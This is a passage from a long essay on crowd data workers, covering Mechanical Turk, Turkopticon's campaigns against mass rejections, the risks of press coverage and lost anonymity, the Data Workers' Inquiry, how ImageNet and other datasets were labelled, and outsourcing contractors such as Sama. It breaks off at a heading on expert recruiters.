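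She won a grant and invited everyone who had ever contributed to Turkopticon to a series of workshops about its future. Forty workers took part. The plan had been to hire a professional organiser, but the group decided to train Turkers instead, with help from a workers' centre in San Diego. A committee formed, with members in the United States, Britain and Venezuela. Only Turkers could vote on its key decisions.

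Handing over the software was harder. Irani first arranged for two Turkers to learn web programming, but the site depended on so many layers of code that learning to run it would have taken years. She then tried to rebuild it with ready-made tools, but the only one that could do the job was too expensive. Eventually, volunteer programmers from the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of people in different technology jobs, maintained the site and took instructions from the committee. Turkers therefore controlled Turkopticon but could not run it alone. They also needed donations to pay for the time Turkers spent organising.

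In 2020 the committee surveyed Turkers to find a problem they agreed on. It avoided asking what the minimum wage should be, because that was likely to cause an argument. The overwhelming majority of respondents wanted Amazon to stop mass rejections, in which a requester collected a large batch of work and then rejected all or most of it. This had happened to Sherry Stanley, a Turker in West Virginia who became the first worker to serve as Turkopticon's lead organiser. She stopped after about 80 simple HITs to see whether the requester would approve them. She soon had more than 80 rejections, and neither the requester nor Amazon answered her.

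Stories in Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023) show how long the damage lasted. One requester rejected 57 of a worker's HITs, and the worker's approval rate fell to 96 per cent. The worker still needed about 5,000 more approved HITs to return to 99 per cent. This is plausible, since a worker with 57 rejections needs 5,643 approvals in total for a 99 per cent rate.

Signatories of a petition that began in 2021 demanded that, when a requester rejected everything, Amazon count only a limited number of the rejections against each worker's approval rate, for example ten a day. They also wanted Amazon to consult the worker forums about further solutions. They accepted that requesters needed to be able to reject bad work, and under the limit requesters would still not have had to pay for it.

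With the cap, a Turker with 990 approvals from 1,000 submissions who then had 50 HITs rejected in a day would have seen her approval rate drop to 98 per cent instead of 94, and would have kept her access to HITs that required 95. The cap would have burdened honest requesters very little. Careless workers could not have used it to protect their approval rates, because it applied only when a requester rejected everyone's work.

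A few thousand people signed. Amazon wrote to the committee and met with it over three years, but never adopted the cap. At their last meeting, the organisers brought a Turker whose approval rate had fallen so far that she could no longer work. Krista Pawloski, who was there, said Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair but claimed it could not remove them from workers' records.

In 2022 a requester called AI Insights rejected the work on all 70,000 of its one-cent HITs. The organisers say Amazon took six months to acknowledge that an error in the requester's code had caused the rejections, and then refused to compensate anyone. The unpaid wages came to only $700, so the cost is very unlikely to have been why Amazon refused, but paying would have meant accepting responsibility for what requesters did. Amazon's reasons are known only from the organisers' account.

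Turkopticon had more success with suspended accounts. One woman lost access to her account and earnings for two weeks because Amazon's software had detected two people, her and her son, working over the same wireless connection. Amazon ignored her appeal until Turkopticon took up the case, and then admitted the mistake. Pawloski wrote in *In These Times* that the group had helped more than 1,000 Turkers with wrongful suspensions over the past few years, though nobody outside the group has checked the number. Reinstatement gave each worker back an income and an approval record.

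Amazon had less to lose by agreeing to these requests. Restoring one account corrected an error without changing the rules, and the organisers did work that Amazon's support staff should have done. The organisers also sent Amazon a weekly list of requesters with low approval ratings. Irani had hoped that worker leadership would stop Amazon from relying on unpaid repairs, but for suspensions at least, it seems to have made the repairs better organised.

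### What each tool depended on

The three tools made different demands on the people involved:

| | Turkopticon | Dynamo | Fair Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What workers had to do | Write reviews and, later, help run the group | Do a verification HIT, vote, write and reach agreement | Report how long a HIT took |
| What requesters had to do | Nothing | Sign the guidelines and follow them | Add a line of code and pay the bonuses |
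| What it needed from Amazon | Web pages that the extension could read; later, new rules on rejection and help with suspensions | A way to verify workers | The existing bonus system |
| Who maintained it | Its founders and volunteer moderators, then a workers' committee with volunteer programmers | University researchers | University researchers |
| What was left after the closure | An organisation and over half a million reviews | The guidelines | A method for pricing tasks |

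Turkopticon's reviews had the widest reach, probably because they did not need requesters' consent. A requester could lose workers over a rating without even knowing about it. Dynamo's guidelines and Fair Work relied on requesters to volunteer, so the Turkers they could help most were those already working for considerate requesters. If Fair Work had spread, though, it would have put money directly into workers' accounts, while Turkopticon could only help its users find the better jobs that existed.

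All three tools also depended on Amazon not interfering with something they needed. Dynamo lost its means of verifying members within about a year. Amazon could probably have broken Turkopticon's extension by redesigning its pages, but it had little reason to do so, because the tool made the site more bearable and cost Amazon nothing.

When Mechanical Turk closed, the reviews immediately lost most of their value. A warning about a requester on one site is little help on another, where the same company may use a different name or hire through an intermediary. Fair Work's script no longer had any HITs to time. Academics who recruit elsewhere can still use the guidelines, at least the parts about pay and privacy.

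The organisation was better prepared because its committee had decided in 2024 to support data workers on every platform. Irani and Silberman had written ten years earlier that the relationships they formed by maintaining Turkopticon might outlast the software, "at least for a while". When news of the closure broke, dozens of Turkers contacted Pawloski.

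## Whether publicity helps or harms workers

Turkopticon's organisers took workers' complaints to the press, while some Turkers on Reddit feared that any coverage, good or bad, would reduce their income. Data on requesters' total spending and the number of workers could test that fear, because workers' average income is the first divided by the second.

Press coverage raises workers' average income when it increases requesters' spending by a larger percentage than it increases the workforce. Suppose requesters spend $100,000 a week and 10,000 workers share it, averaging $10 each. A newspaper article brings in 10 per cent more workers. If it also raises spending by 2 per cent, 11,000 workers share $102,000 and the average falls to $9.27. If it raises spending by 15 per cent, they share $115,000 and the average rises to $10.45.

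Average earnings can fall without anyone earning less. In the first case, the 1,000 newcomers might try a few HITs, earn $2 each and leave. Together they would earn exactly the extra $2,000, and the original workers would still earn $10 each. But if the newcomers were quick and used scripts to catch the best HITs, the original workers could lose far more than the drop in the average.

### Who could have checked

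To test the claim, a researcher would need weekly figures for payments and for the number of people working, with newcomers counted separately. She would also need to study several articles, because spending changed for many other reasons. For example, around 2016 Silberman and Irani found a batch of 136,725 estate-agent HITs at four cents each, which would have cost about $5,500 even with only one answer per HIT. In a week with $100,000 in total payments, that batch would hide a 2 per cent rise caused by an article.

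Amazon's payment records must have held all this, but Amazon does not appear to have published it, and outsiders had only parts of it. The records of posted batches that Dube and colleagues used overlapped with Ipeirotis's frequent surveys for more than two years. A researcher could have compared the two around the dates of news stories, but nobody seems to have done so. The batch records show what requesters offered rather than what they paid, and the survey counts are least reliable for occasional workers, whom an article would be most likely to bring in.

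The number of workers to divide by was also uncertain. Silberman and Irani cite an estimate of 50,000 active workers and another of 1,000 to 10,000 "full-time equivalents". The same $100,000 would be $2 a week for each active worker, but between $10 and $100 a week for each full-time equivalent. An error in the number of workers would cancel out in a comparison of two weeks if it were the same proportion of the total in both.

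### Requesters who came for cheap labour

The best evidence of how press coverage affected the market is an observation by Kristy Milland, who ran the forum Turker Nation. Irani and Silberman report that journalists hoped to shock readers by revealing that Turkers made $1 to $2 an hour. Milland noticed that some readers instead learned where to get data processed cheaply, and came to Mechanical Turk expecting to pay that little. The figure came from Irani and Silberman's own informal surveys, so their research had helped to advertise low pay.

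In *Difference Work*, an interview (Irani and Sengul-Jones), Irani attributes the same observation to "some workers", who may include Milland. Neither account gives any numbers. Milland was well placed to notice new requesters and what they offered, but she could not have seen requesters who read an article and decided to stay away.

If she was right, exposés brought in extra spending at bad rates, rather than simply frightening requesters off as one Turker on Reddit had predicted. Suppose a Turker earns $10 for two hours' work a week, then spends another 40 minutes on HITs from a new requester who pays $1.50 an hour. Her weekly income rises to $11, while her hourly pay falls from $5 to about $4.13. She may be glad of the extra dollar, and is clearly worse off only if her existing requesters read the same article and cut their pay, which Dube and colleagues' estimates suggest they could have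 done without losing many workers.

Coverage could also affect companies that depended on crowd workers. Irani once sat on a panel beside the head of a crowdsourcing firm, who wrote "NO CONTROVERSY" in his notebook. She concluded that a public argument about labour could weaken his pitch to investors. At other industry events, she and Silberman heard people worry that governments would regulate crowdsourcing if firms did not improve conditions themselves. Publicity therefore seems to have given workers some leverage, although executives might respond by making workers less visible rather than paying them more.

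Legislators did little in response. In September 2026, Krystal Kauffman wrote in Tech Policy Press that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal had drawn attention to the treatment of data workers. The United States still had no comprehensive federal law protecting these workers.

Irani and Silberman kept talking to the press, but they helped with a story only if the journalist also spoke to workers. Journalists needed sources, which gave the two researchers leverage. They also told reporters that Turkopticon was a small part of what Turkers had built, and sent them to forum moderators. When a university lecturer invited them to speak as experts in an online course, they suggested Rochelle LaPlante, a moderator on MTurk Grind, who gave the interview instead. Irani and Silberman do not report whether the resulting articles were any better or attracted fewer low-paying requesters.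 Speaking to workers did not guarantee accurate coverage, since Turkers on Reddit had complained of being misrepresented even after giving interviews.

### The letters to Jeff Bezos

In 2014 Milland organised a campaign on Dynamo that asked Turkers to write to Jeff Bezos about themselves. In *If he just knew who we were*, Panteli, Rapti and Scholarios (2019) analysed the 31 letters that 30 workers had made public by January 2015. Six of the writers were Indian, one was Canadian and the rest were American. They ranged in age from their twenties to their sixties, and their backgrounds included caring and medicine. One was a 68-year-old with a PhD who had started turking out of loneliness after her husband died.

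The organisers asked everyone to say that Turkers were human beings, that they were skilled, and that they needed better communication with requesters and Amazon. They also told writers to "keep it POSITIVE" because the letters were an introduction rather than a list of grievances. Members commented on one another's drafts. One advised a writer to say more about her life and her reasons for turking, and another suggested cutting quotations from requesters.

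Within this friendly format, the letters asked for secure and efficient payment for workers in India, new features for workers, and a formal way to complain about exploitative requesters. One letter pointed out that Amazon let customers rate its sellers and asked why Turkers could not rate requesters. Only seven of the 31 letters were entirely positive.

The campaign was slow to start. Salehi and colleagues report that it launched in early October and that its organisers raised $60 to pay other Turkers to read about it for three minutes. After weeks of discussion, only six people had submitted letters. With the group's permission, the researchers asked a journalist they knew for advice, then set a deadline for finishing the letters. An article in The Guardian prompted another burst of writing. Its headline included the words "I am a human being, not an algorithm", from one of Milland's two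 letters.

Other outlets followed. Engadget's *Amazon's Mechanical Turk workers want to be treated like humans* (2014) reported that workers wanted to be seen as skilled, rather than as unskilled or working for "beer money". This was much closer to the portrayal Turkers wanted than the sweatshop stories had been. One person on the campaign forum valued Turkers' chance to speak "in their own voice rather than being cast as a sweatshop".

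The effect of the letters is harder to establish. Milland, the organiser, told the forum that they had persuaded Amazon to pay Indian Turkers directly instead of by cheque, and members celebrated. The change would have helped people waiting for cheques from abroad, but Milland's account is the only evidence linking it to the letters. Salehi and colleagues quote an organiser who reassured a doubtful Turker that two people had already received personal replies to their emails, and that one had "even got action". If that action was the change in payment, a private email may have achieved it without press coverage. Amazon had made no public response when Engadget wrote about the campaign in December, and Panteli and colleagues call the campaign's overall effect "inconclusive".

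Payment problems continued elsewhere. In 2024, a researcher spoke to seven workers for Data Workers' Inquiry's *The Impact of Gift Card Payments on MTurk Workers*. Amazon had paid them, or was still paying them, in credit for its own site. The workers came from Pakistan, Colombia, the Philippines, Venezuela, Brazil, India and Kenya. They wanted to choose how they were paid.

Workers had much more control over the letters than over an ordinary news story, but they did not share that control equally. The organisers wanted to show, among other things, that Turkers were not always cheap labour from developing countries. Their one apparent success benefited workers in India, whom this message did little to help. Because workers were asked for positive letters, the letters are also poor evidence of how satisfied Turkers were, although asking for them was a sensible way to approach the head of a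 company.

One Turker warned that even this campaign was risky because it might attract legislators' attention to crowd work and threaten the whole system. The researchers invited the Turker to help revise the campaign's goals and to write a letter about these concerns, but this did not remove the risk.

### What an account number could reveal

Publicity also carried personal risks, and Turkers were less anonymous than they seemed. *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013), from the University of Texas at Austin, describes the common assumption that requesters and workers did not know each other's identities. Requesters saw a 14-character worker ID instead of a name. But many Turkers were also Amazon customers, and Matthew Lease and several collaborators found that a worker ID could lead to that worker's public Amazon profile.

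The profile showed whatever the person had made public, which for some included identifying details. In *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous*, Lease (2013) explained that workers might have shared this information without realising that anyone could link it to their turking. An academic who published survey answers with the worker IDs attached could have accidentally exposed respondents, including those who had answered questions about their health or politics. The full paper, of the same name, warned that the discovery could affect how university ethics boards oversaw such research.

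A news story that left out a Turker's name could therefore still identify her. If it included a screenshot showing her worker ID, a requester who recognised the ID could connect her complaint to her work, and anyone else might have been able to find her profile. To conceal her identity, the reporter had to know that the ID could identify her, which even specialists in crowd work had apparently not realised before 2013.

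*Our Privacy Needs to be Protected at All Costs* (2017), a study of Turkers' privacy experiences, describes the threat of rejection. This threat made it harder for workers to protect their privacy while they worked. A worker who reached an intrusive question halfway through a survey could return the HIT and lose the time she had spent, or skip the question and risk rejection. Lying was safer than either, which may be one reason so many workers in the 2023 survey said they had given false demographic answers.

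Workers also feared suspension for speaking out. When Dynamo opened, one Turker asked whether it would collect worker IDs, because Amazon could then subpoena the IDs to find out whom to suspend. A 2021 IT for Change report on microwork has a section on the "ever-present threat of suspension". The evidence for this fear is much better than the evidence for reprisals. Amazon also suspended people by mistake, so a Turker who lost her account the week after an interview could not have known whether the interview was the reason.

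The letter-writers put their stories on a public website despite this risk. Panteli and colleagues studied only what people wrote during the campaign, so they could not tell whether anyone later lost work as a result.

### Workers who research their own workplaces

The Data Workers' Inquiry gives workers much more control than a letter or an interview. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist, had spent years interviewing people who labelled data, in places such as Buenos Aires and Bulgaria. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she recalls realising that she had built a career on their stories while their working conditions stayed the same. In 2023 she began planning the Inquiry, in which workers would do the research themselves. It is named after a questionnaire of 100 questions that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880.

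By 2025, 25 workers from ten countries had taken part and produced 21 works, among them podcasts, comics, written reports and animated films. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, describe the process in four stages:

1. The organisers recruit workers, discuss the risks with them and sign contracts.
2. Each worker chooses a question, learns research methods and interviews colleagues, with an adviser from the team.
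3. The worker analyses the results and chooses how to present them, and a local lawyer checks the work before publication.
4. The team publishes it under a licence that lets others reuse it, and supports any organising that follows.

The project pays workers €35 an hour, the rate a German university would pay a junior researcher. For the usual 50 to 70 hours, a worker receives €1,750 to €2,450. Each inquiry also has a budget for paying interviewees, illustrators and others, which addresses the complaint on r/mturk about unpaid interviews. The licence helps with another complaint, since journalists can quote a finished film or report without asking its author to retell the story.

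Workers have made very different choices about what to reveal. Three people who moderated content for Meta through the outsourcing firm Telus Digital in Germany made a podcast that named both companies, although they had signed confidentiality agreements. To hide their identities, they used pseudonyms, had their voices distorted, and spoke German because their accents in English might have identified them. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia who works for several platforms, put her own name on an animated film about her work but, after consulting other workers, did not name the platforms.

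Neither the moderators nor Fuentes Anaya wanted to be wholly visible or wholly hidden, though a newspaper might have treated both cases as a choice between a named and an anonymous source. The moderators wanted people to know which companies they worked for, while Fuentes Anaya wanted credit for her film without exposing the platforms that gave her and her colleagues work.

The clearest practical result came from an inquiry by Botlhokwa Ranta, a former content moderator at Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. While interviewing migrant women, she learned that some former Sama workers had lost their jobs and could not afford to go home. She and the project's organisers helped set up a fund that paid for passports and tickets for 11 women. Fuentes Anaya testified at the European Parliament, where Miceli also read out a letter from the moderators in Germany. The project also supported the launch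 of a Data Labelers Association in Kenya.

Some of the other results are harder to credit to the project. Miceli lists support for a works council that the German moderators founded, but Miceli and colleagues say the moderators already had a council when they joined. She acknowledges that the project could not change the conditions in which most data workers live. Reliving abuse also distressed some participants so much that she brought in a trauma therapist, and she now thinks she should have done so sooner.

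The project also chose people who were likely to want to speak. According to Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology*, participants had to already belong to a union, works council, workers' community or advocacy group. This made sense for safety, since experienced organisers know more about the risks and have people to turn to. But it means the project cannot show whether the Turkers who sent reporters away would have taken part on the same terms. The approach is also expensive. Paying 1,000 workers €35 an hour for 50 hours would cost €1.75 million, excluding lawyers and illustrators.

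### When speaking out costs other people their jobs

The organisers ask, "Who gets to be visible, and at what cost?" Events at Sama suggest that visibility may also harm workers who never chose it. In an earlier lawsuit, moderators in Kenya alleged that Sama's contract to moderate content for Meta had ended as a punishment for organising and speaking up. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions* reports that they also accused Majorel, another outsourcing firm, of telling recruiters to avoid former Sama staff. Meta and Sama said that the job losses were redundancies.

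A similar dispute followed in 2026, when Sama workers spoke publicly about intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses that they had labelled. Meta ended its contract with Sama. *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (Capital FM, 2026) reports that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. According to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*, Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, Sama said nobody had told it of any failure, and a Kenyan workers' organisation said the real reason was that workers had spoken out. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by November Sama was liquidating and blamed lawsuits.

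The timing makes retaliation plausible but does not prove it, since a client can also drop a supplier over quality or because the supplier has leaked private footage. The coverage led to an inquiry by Britain's data regulator, a privacy investigation in Kenya and an American class action over Meta's marketing of the glasses. But these cases were mainly about the privacy of people who used the glasses or appeared in the footage, so they offered little to workers in Nairobi who had lost their jobs.

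Anonymity would not have helped the other staff. If a client leaves because of a story, everyone on the contract loses work, including people who said nothing and might have voted against speaking. Mechanical Turk had many requesters, so losing one would usually have mattered less, but some Turkers on Reddit still feared this kind of harm.

### Which objections more control would answer

Most of the Turkers' objections to publicity were about its terms, such as unpaid interviews and stories decided in advance. The letters and the Inquiry addressed many of these objections, and some workers then revealed a great deal about illness, debt and family life. Irani and Silberman also found that a few Turkers were willing to talk to the press often. This is good evidence that many workers objected to how others portrayed them rather than to publicity itself.

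Not every worker wants publicity. Panteli and colleagues note that some microworkers like being invisible because it lets them avoid surveillance by requesters. Only 30 people published letters to Bezos, on a platform with tens of thousands of active workers. Many of the rest may never have heard of the campaign or may have had no time to write, but some would probably have preferred that nobody wrote to him.

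Giving more control to the person who speaks also doesn't help workers who fear that any publicity will reduce their income. Even if a Turker approved every word of an article, it could still attract requesters looking for cheap labour, or 1,000 new workers to compete for the same HITs. Other workers on the forum would share the consequences without having had any say. Dynamo's researchers asked the letter campaign's members for permission before approaching a journalist, which is more than most reporters did. But those members had already decided that they wanted attention, and nobody had a way to ask all the other workers.

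## The workers behind machine-learning datasets

The finished datasets did not mention most of the Turkers who labelled photographs for researchers, so these workers never had to choose between publicity and privacy. ImageNet, the best-known case, is a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. By August 2014 it held 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 categories. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), about 49,000 Turkers from 167 countries labelled it over several years.

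From 2010, ImageNet's makers ran a yearly competition in which programs had to name the object in a photograph. The competition used 1,000 categories and, from 2012, about 1.28 million training photographs. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) write in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that accuracy on this smaller set is still the most widely reported measure in visual recognition.

### From search results to one label

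Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how a photograph got its label:

1. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
2. They looked for each category on several image search engines. To get more results they added words, so that "whippet" also became "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and translated the searches into other languages.
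3. Turkers saw a set of these candidate images with a definition of the category, and marked the ones that contained it.
4. For a sample of images in each category, at least ten Turkers voted on every image. From these votes the makers estimated how likely an image was to be right, given the mix of yes and no votes.
5. For the remaining images, they collected votes until that probability reached a fixed threshold.
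6. An image that passed went into the dataset under the category's name.

It took fewer votes to confirm that an image showed a cat than that it showed a Burmese cat. Invented numbers can illustrate why. Suppose half the candidate images for each category are right, and workers say yes to 90 per cent of those. For "cat", they also wrongly say yes to 10 per cent of the others. Each yes vote then multiplies the odds that the image is right by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Two yes votes give odds of 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99 per cent. For "Burmese cat", workers might wrongly say yes to 40 per cent of the others, because many of them show similar cats. Each yes vote then multiplies the odds by only 2.25, so it takes five yes votes to pass 98 per cent.

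Researchers who downloaded the competition set got photographs with one label each, but no record of how many people had voted on each photograph. In their description of the voting, Russakovsky and colleagues call the workers "users" and do not give their number or pay. *Discipline and Label* (2024) notes that earlier critical histories of ImageNet examined how it made some kinds of labour invisible.

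*Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), which later repeated the labelling, does report pay. American Turkers earned $1.50 for a HIT of 480 candidate images, about a third of a cent per image. A worker who spent one second on each image would have made $11.25 an hour, and one who spent three seconds would have made $3.75. The requesters paid workers $20,304 for 13,536 approved HITs and paid Amazon another $4,060.80.

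### Whose mistakes were they?

Russakovsky and colleagues report that 99.7 per cent of labels were correct when an independent group of people checked labels in 80 categories. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the competition's validation images and found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images fitted more than one category, and 3.8 per cent fitted none.

The gap is probably so large because people answered different questions in the two checks. One photograph carried the label "Saharan horned viper" but showed a sidewinder, and a non-expert can barely tell the two snakes apart. Ten people who see it beside the words "Saharan horned viper" will probably all say yes. The arithmetic for the Burmese cat assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If they all make the same mistake, more votes only make the wrong label look more certain. Volkov and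 colleagues had annotators compare related categories, look up species, and rewrite definitions that did not match the pictures.

They blame many of the original faults on "minimally trained crowd workers", but their own experience suggests that lack of training was only part of the problem. They recruited and trained seven annotators, gave them a group chat, and expected the written rules to be enough. The annotators kept running into questions the rules did not answer, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror as a face, and the team repeatedly changed the rules in response. A Turker who noticed the same problem could only tick the image or leave it unticked.

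Many labels were also arbitrary before any Turker saw them. Volkov and colleagues say the search used to find an image typically determined which object the label named. Turkers who confirmed that a photograph showed a barbershop were right, even if it also showed a television, a vase and two clocks.

### What a majority vote throws away

Many datasets use a simpler rule than ImageNet's and publish whatever most workers chose. Suppose five workers judge whether three comments are hateful, at 5 cents a judgement:

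| | A | B | C | D | E | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hateful |
| Comment 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Hateful |
| Comment 3 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not hateful |

The fifteen judgements have become three labels. Someone who trains a program on these labels cannot tell that everyone agreed about comment 1 while comment 2 passed by one vote. They also cannot see that D and E gave the same dissenting answers on comments 2 and 3, which suggests that they read the comments differently and were not just careless. The published labels also don't show what the workers earned. If the requester's software pays only for judgements that match the majority, A, B and C each earn 15 cents, while D and E each earn 5.

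Collecting more votes reduces the effect of carelessness but makes this kind of disagreement harder to see. If each worker is right 80 per cent of the time and errors are random, a majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of 11 about 99 per cent. But if one group makes up a fifth of the workforce, and 90 per cent of its members find a comment hateful while 10 per cent of other workers do, then 26 per cent of all workers find it hateful. With three randomly chosen workers, the majority will call the comment hateful about 17 per cent of the time. With 11, that falls to about 4 per cent, so the requester pays nearly four times as much for a result that is less likely to reflect the minority's view.

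*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) notes that majority labels can be inconsistent, with two similar sentences getting opposite labels. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting silences minorities and typically leaves a Western, white, male point of view. But the majority view must depend on who does the work. In *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues cite research in which women made up more than 60 per cent of American annotators.

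Even on factual questions, a person who disagrees with the rest may have noticed something they missed. For *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) had at least four people read each of 200 scientific papers and record what it said about its data. When the readers disagreed, it was usually because some had found a detail that others had missed. The team could discuss every disagreement because the readers were students who met every week. Turkers who disagreed about a photograph had no way to discuss it with one another.

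Publishing every worker's answers would preserve the disagreements between workers, but it could also reveal who they are. Their account numbers could identify them, and so might their age, country and ethnicity together. Replacing account numbers with random codes and giving demographic details in broad categories reduces the risk, but it also removes some of the information that made the answers worth publishing.

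### How often papers mention their labellers

Geiger and colleagues checked whether scientists who train programs on human labels report where the labels came from. They drew 200 papers at random from several disciplines, and 45 of these had produced new human labels. Of the 45, 42 per cent did not identify the labellers, 69 per cent did not report what labellers received, and 84 per cent gave no information about training. None reported paying labellers money. In the 14 papers that mentioned compensation, the authors did the labelling themselves in ten and unpaid volunteers did it in four.

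The 42 per cent comes from only 45 papers, so it could easily be off by 14 points either way. The figures also exclude another 39 papers in which the readers could tell that people had probably made the labels, but the paper never said so.

None of the 45 papers mentioned a crowd work platform. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger et al., 2019), an earlier audit of papers on programs trained on tweets, found 11 that did, none of which reported how much the crowd workers earned.

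Reporting has since improved, at least in research on language. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers:

| Share of labelling tasks | 2018–21 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper says nothing about pay | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Paper gives an actual rate or sum | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Paper says where annotators live | 11.9% | 14.7% |
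| Paper mentions training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Annotators came from a crowd platform | 46.7% | 25.0% |

Some of the improvement comes from a change in who does the labelling. Unpaid work, including authors labelling their own data, rose from 9 to 15 per cent of tasks, and it counts as reported pay. Researchers also used fewer crowd workers and more students, experts and hired assistants, whom they are more likely to know in person. In 2022 the main language conferences began asking authors to fill in a checklist that covers annotation, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in reporting afterwards. They also warn that their search favoured papers that emphasised human annotation, so reporting is probably worse than their figures suggest.

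Their method shows why crowds get less of this work. A team of 12 academics labelled 41 papers by hand, at an estimated cost of €6,300 in staff time, or about €154 a paper. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled the other 1,603 for €8,300, or about €5 a paper, and its labels matched the team's final answers about as often as the academics had agreed with one another.

Díaz and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed CrowdWorkSheets to make dataset makers write such things down. It is a list of questions about each stage of the work, including:

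- what instructions annotators received, and how the requester checked that they were clear
- whose perspectives the requester looked for or screened out
- which platform the requester used, why, and how much it paid
- how annotators disagreed, and how their answers relate to the published labels
- whether annotators can later withdraw their data

A requester who had to answer the form's questions honestly would find it harder to treat workers as interchangeable, and might find out how long a HIT took before deciding what to pay. But the requester fills in the form, and no worker has to confirm the answers. The form is also voluntary. Academic reviewers can ask for it, but a company that keeps its training data secret has no reviewers to satisfy, and companies now buy much of the most valuable annotation.

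### Who took over the work

Amazon named no replacement for Mechanical Turk. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies now supplying human data, and Krista Pawloski adds Outlier, Appen and Telus. They organise workers in roughly three ways, although some companies use more than one:

| | Open marketplace | Managed contractor | Expert recruiter |
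|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Mechanical Turk, Prolific | Sama, Telus Digital | Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI's Outlier |
| Who knows workers' names | The platform | The contractor | The recruiter |
| Who sets pay | The requester, sometimes above a platform minimum | The contractor, out of what its client pays | The recruiter, project by project |
| What workers must keep secret | Depends on the task | The material and often the client | The project, and the client if they know it |
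| How workers find one another | Forums they build | At work, in group chats and through unions | Company chat channels and outside forums |

On the open marketplaces, workers and clients were often hidden from each other. Requesters on Mechanical Turk often used pseudonyms. Pawloski writes in In These Times that she once said "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in a day and was "pretty sure" she knew who the client was. She also helped train a program to find brick kilns in satellite pictures to help track child labour, which she remembers as one of her favourite jobs. Other workers moderated videos that included beheadings. A Turker who did not know who the client was could not decide whether she wanted to help it, or complain to it when something went wrong.

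Newer marketplaces have changed some of the terms of work. Prolific, for example, requires researchers to offer at least a minimum hourly rate. Díaz and colleagues advise requesters to compare platforms' minimum pay before choosing one. But workers are still scattered and mostly meet on forums.

### Managed contractors

A contractor such as Sama in Nairobi hires and supervises workers and sells what they produce. This restores several of the conditions the Scandinavian designers relied on, including an employer to bargain with. But the client who decides what the work is worth is in another country and has no contract with the workers.

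Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and abuse, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Part of the difference covered offices, managers and other costs. Workers who wanted a rise had to ask Sama, which could offer only what OpenAI would pay for.

In India, Ding Wang, Shantanu Prabhat and Nithya Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), along with people who managed or bought such work. They concluded that the priorities of people higher up dictated what annotators did, and described the way companies organise annotation as an exercise of power. Their study gives reason to doubt that making workers visible is enough, because these annotators' managers knew who they were and what they did all day.

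Some freelancers in the Philippines resembled both contractors' staff and Turkers. Scale AI recruited them through a platform called Remotasks. Like contractors' staff, many shared a workplace, in their case an internet café or small office, but they were no surer of their pay than Turkers. Rebecca Tan and Regine Cabato of the Washington Post interviewed 36 of them in 2023, and all but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments.

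Confidentiality agreements are a larger problem here than they were on Mechanical Turk. Díaz and colleagues note that moderators often sign agreements that bar them from discussing disturbing material with anyone, even to get support. Companies have good reasons to protect the privacy of people in the footage and the details of unreleased products, but an agreement that covers everything a worker sees also covers the evidence she would need in a dispute about pay or safety. The moderators in Germany disguised their voices for the Data Workers' Inquiry because of agreements like these.

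Sharing an employer has nonetheless made organising easier. In April 2025, unions of content moderators from countries including Kenya and the Philippines launched an international alliance in Nairobi. The Kenyan moderators who sued Meta and its contractors also knew whom to sue, as few Turkers would. But a contractor's staff depend heavily on each client, as the layoffs at Sama showed.

American workers in similar jobs have faced similar problems. Wired reported in September 2025 that more than 200 people who rated and improved Google's AI products, mostly through the contractor GlobalLogic, had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some had been organising with the Alphabet Workers Union, and two complained to the federal labour board that their dismissals were unfair. GlobalLogic's staff had compared wages in workplace chats and found that people doing the same job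 earned different amounts. Turkers could compare wages only on forums.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the same union, AWU-CWA, and the campaign group TechEquity, collects American data workers' accounts. Their complaints include low pay, waiting for work, unpaid training and suddenly losing access. Most of these would have been familiar to workers on Mechanical Turk.

### Recruiters of experts

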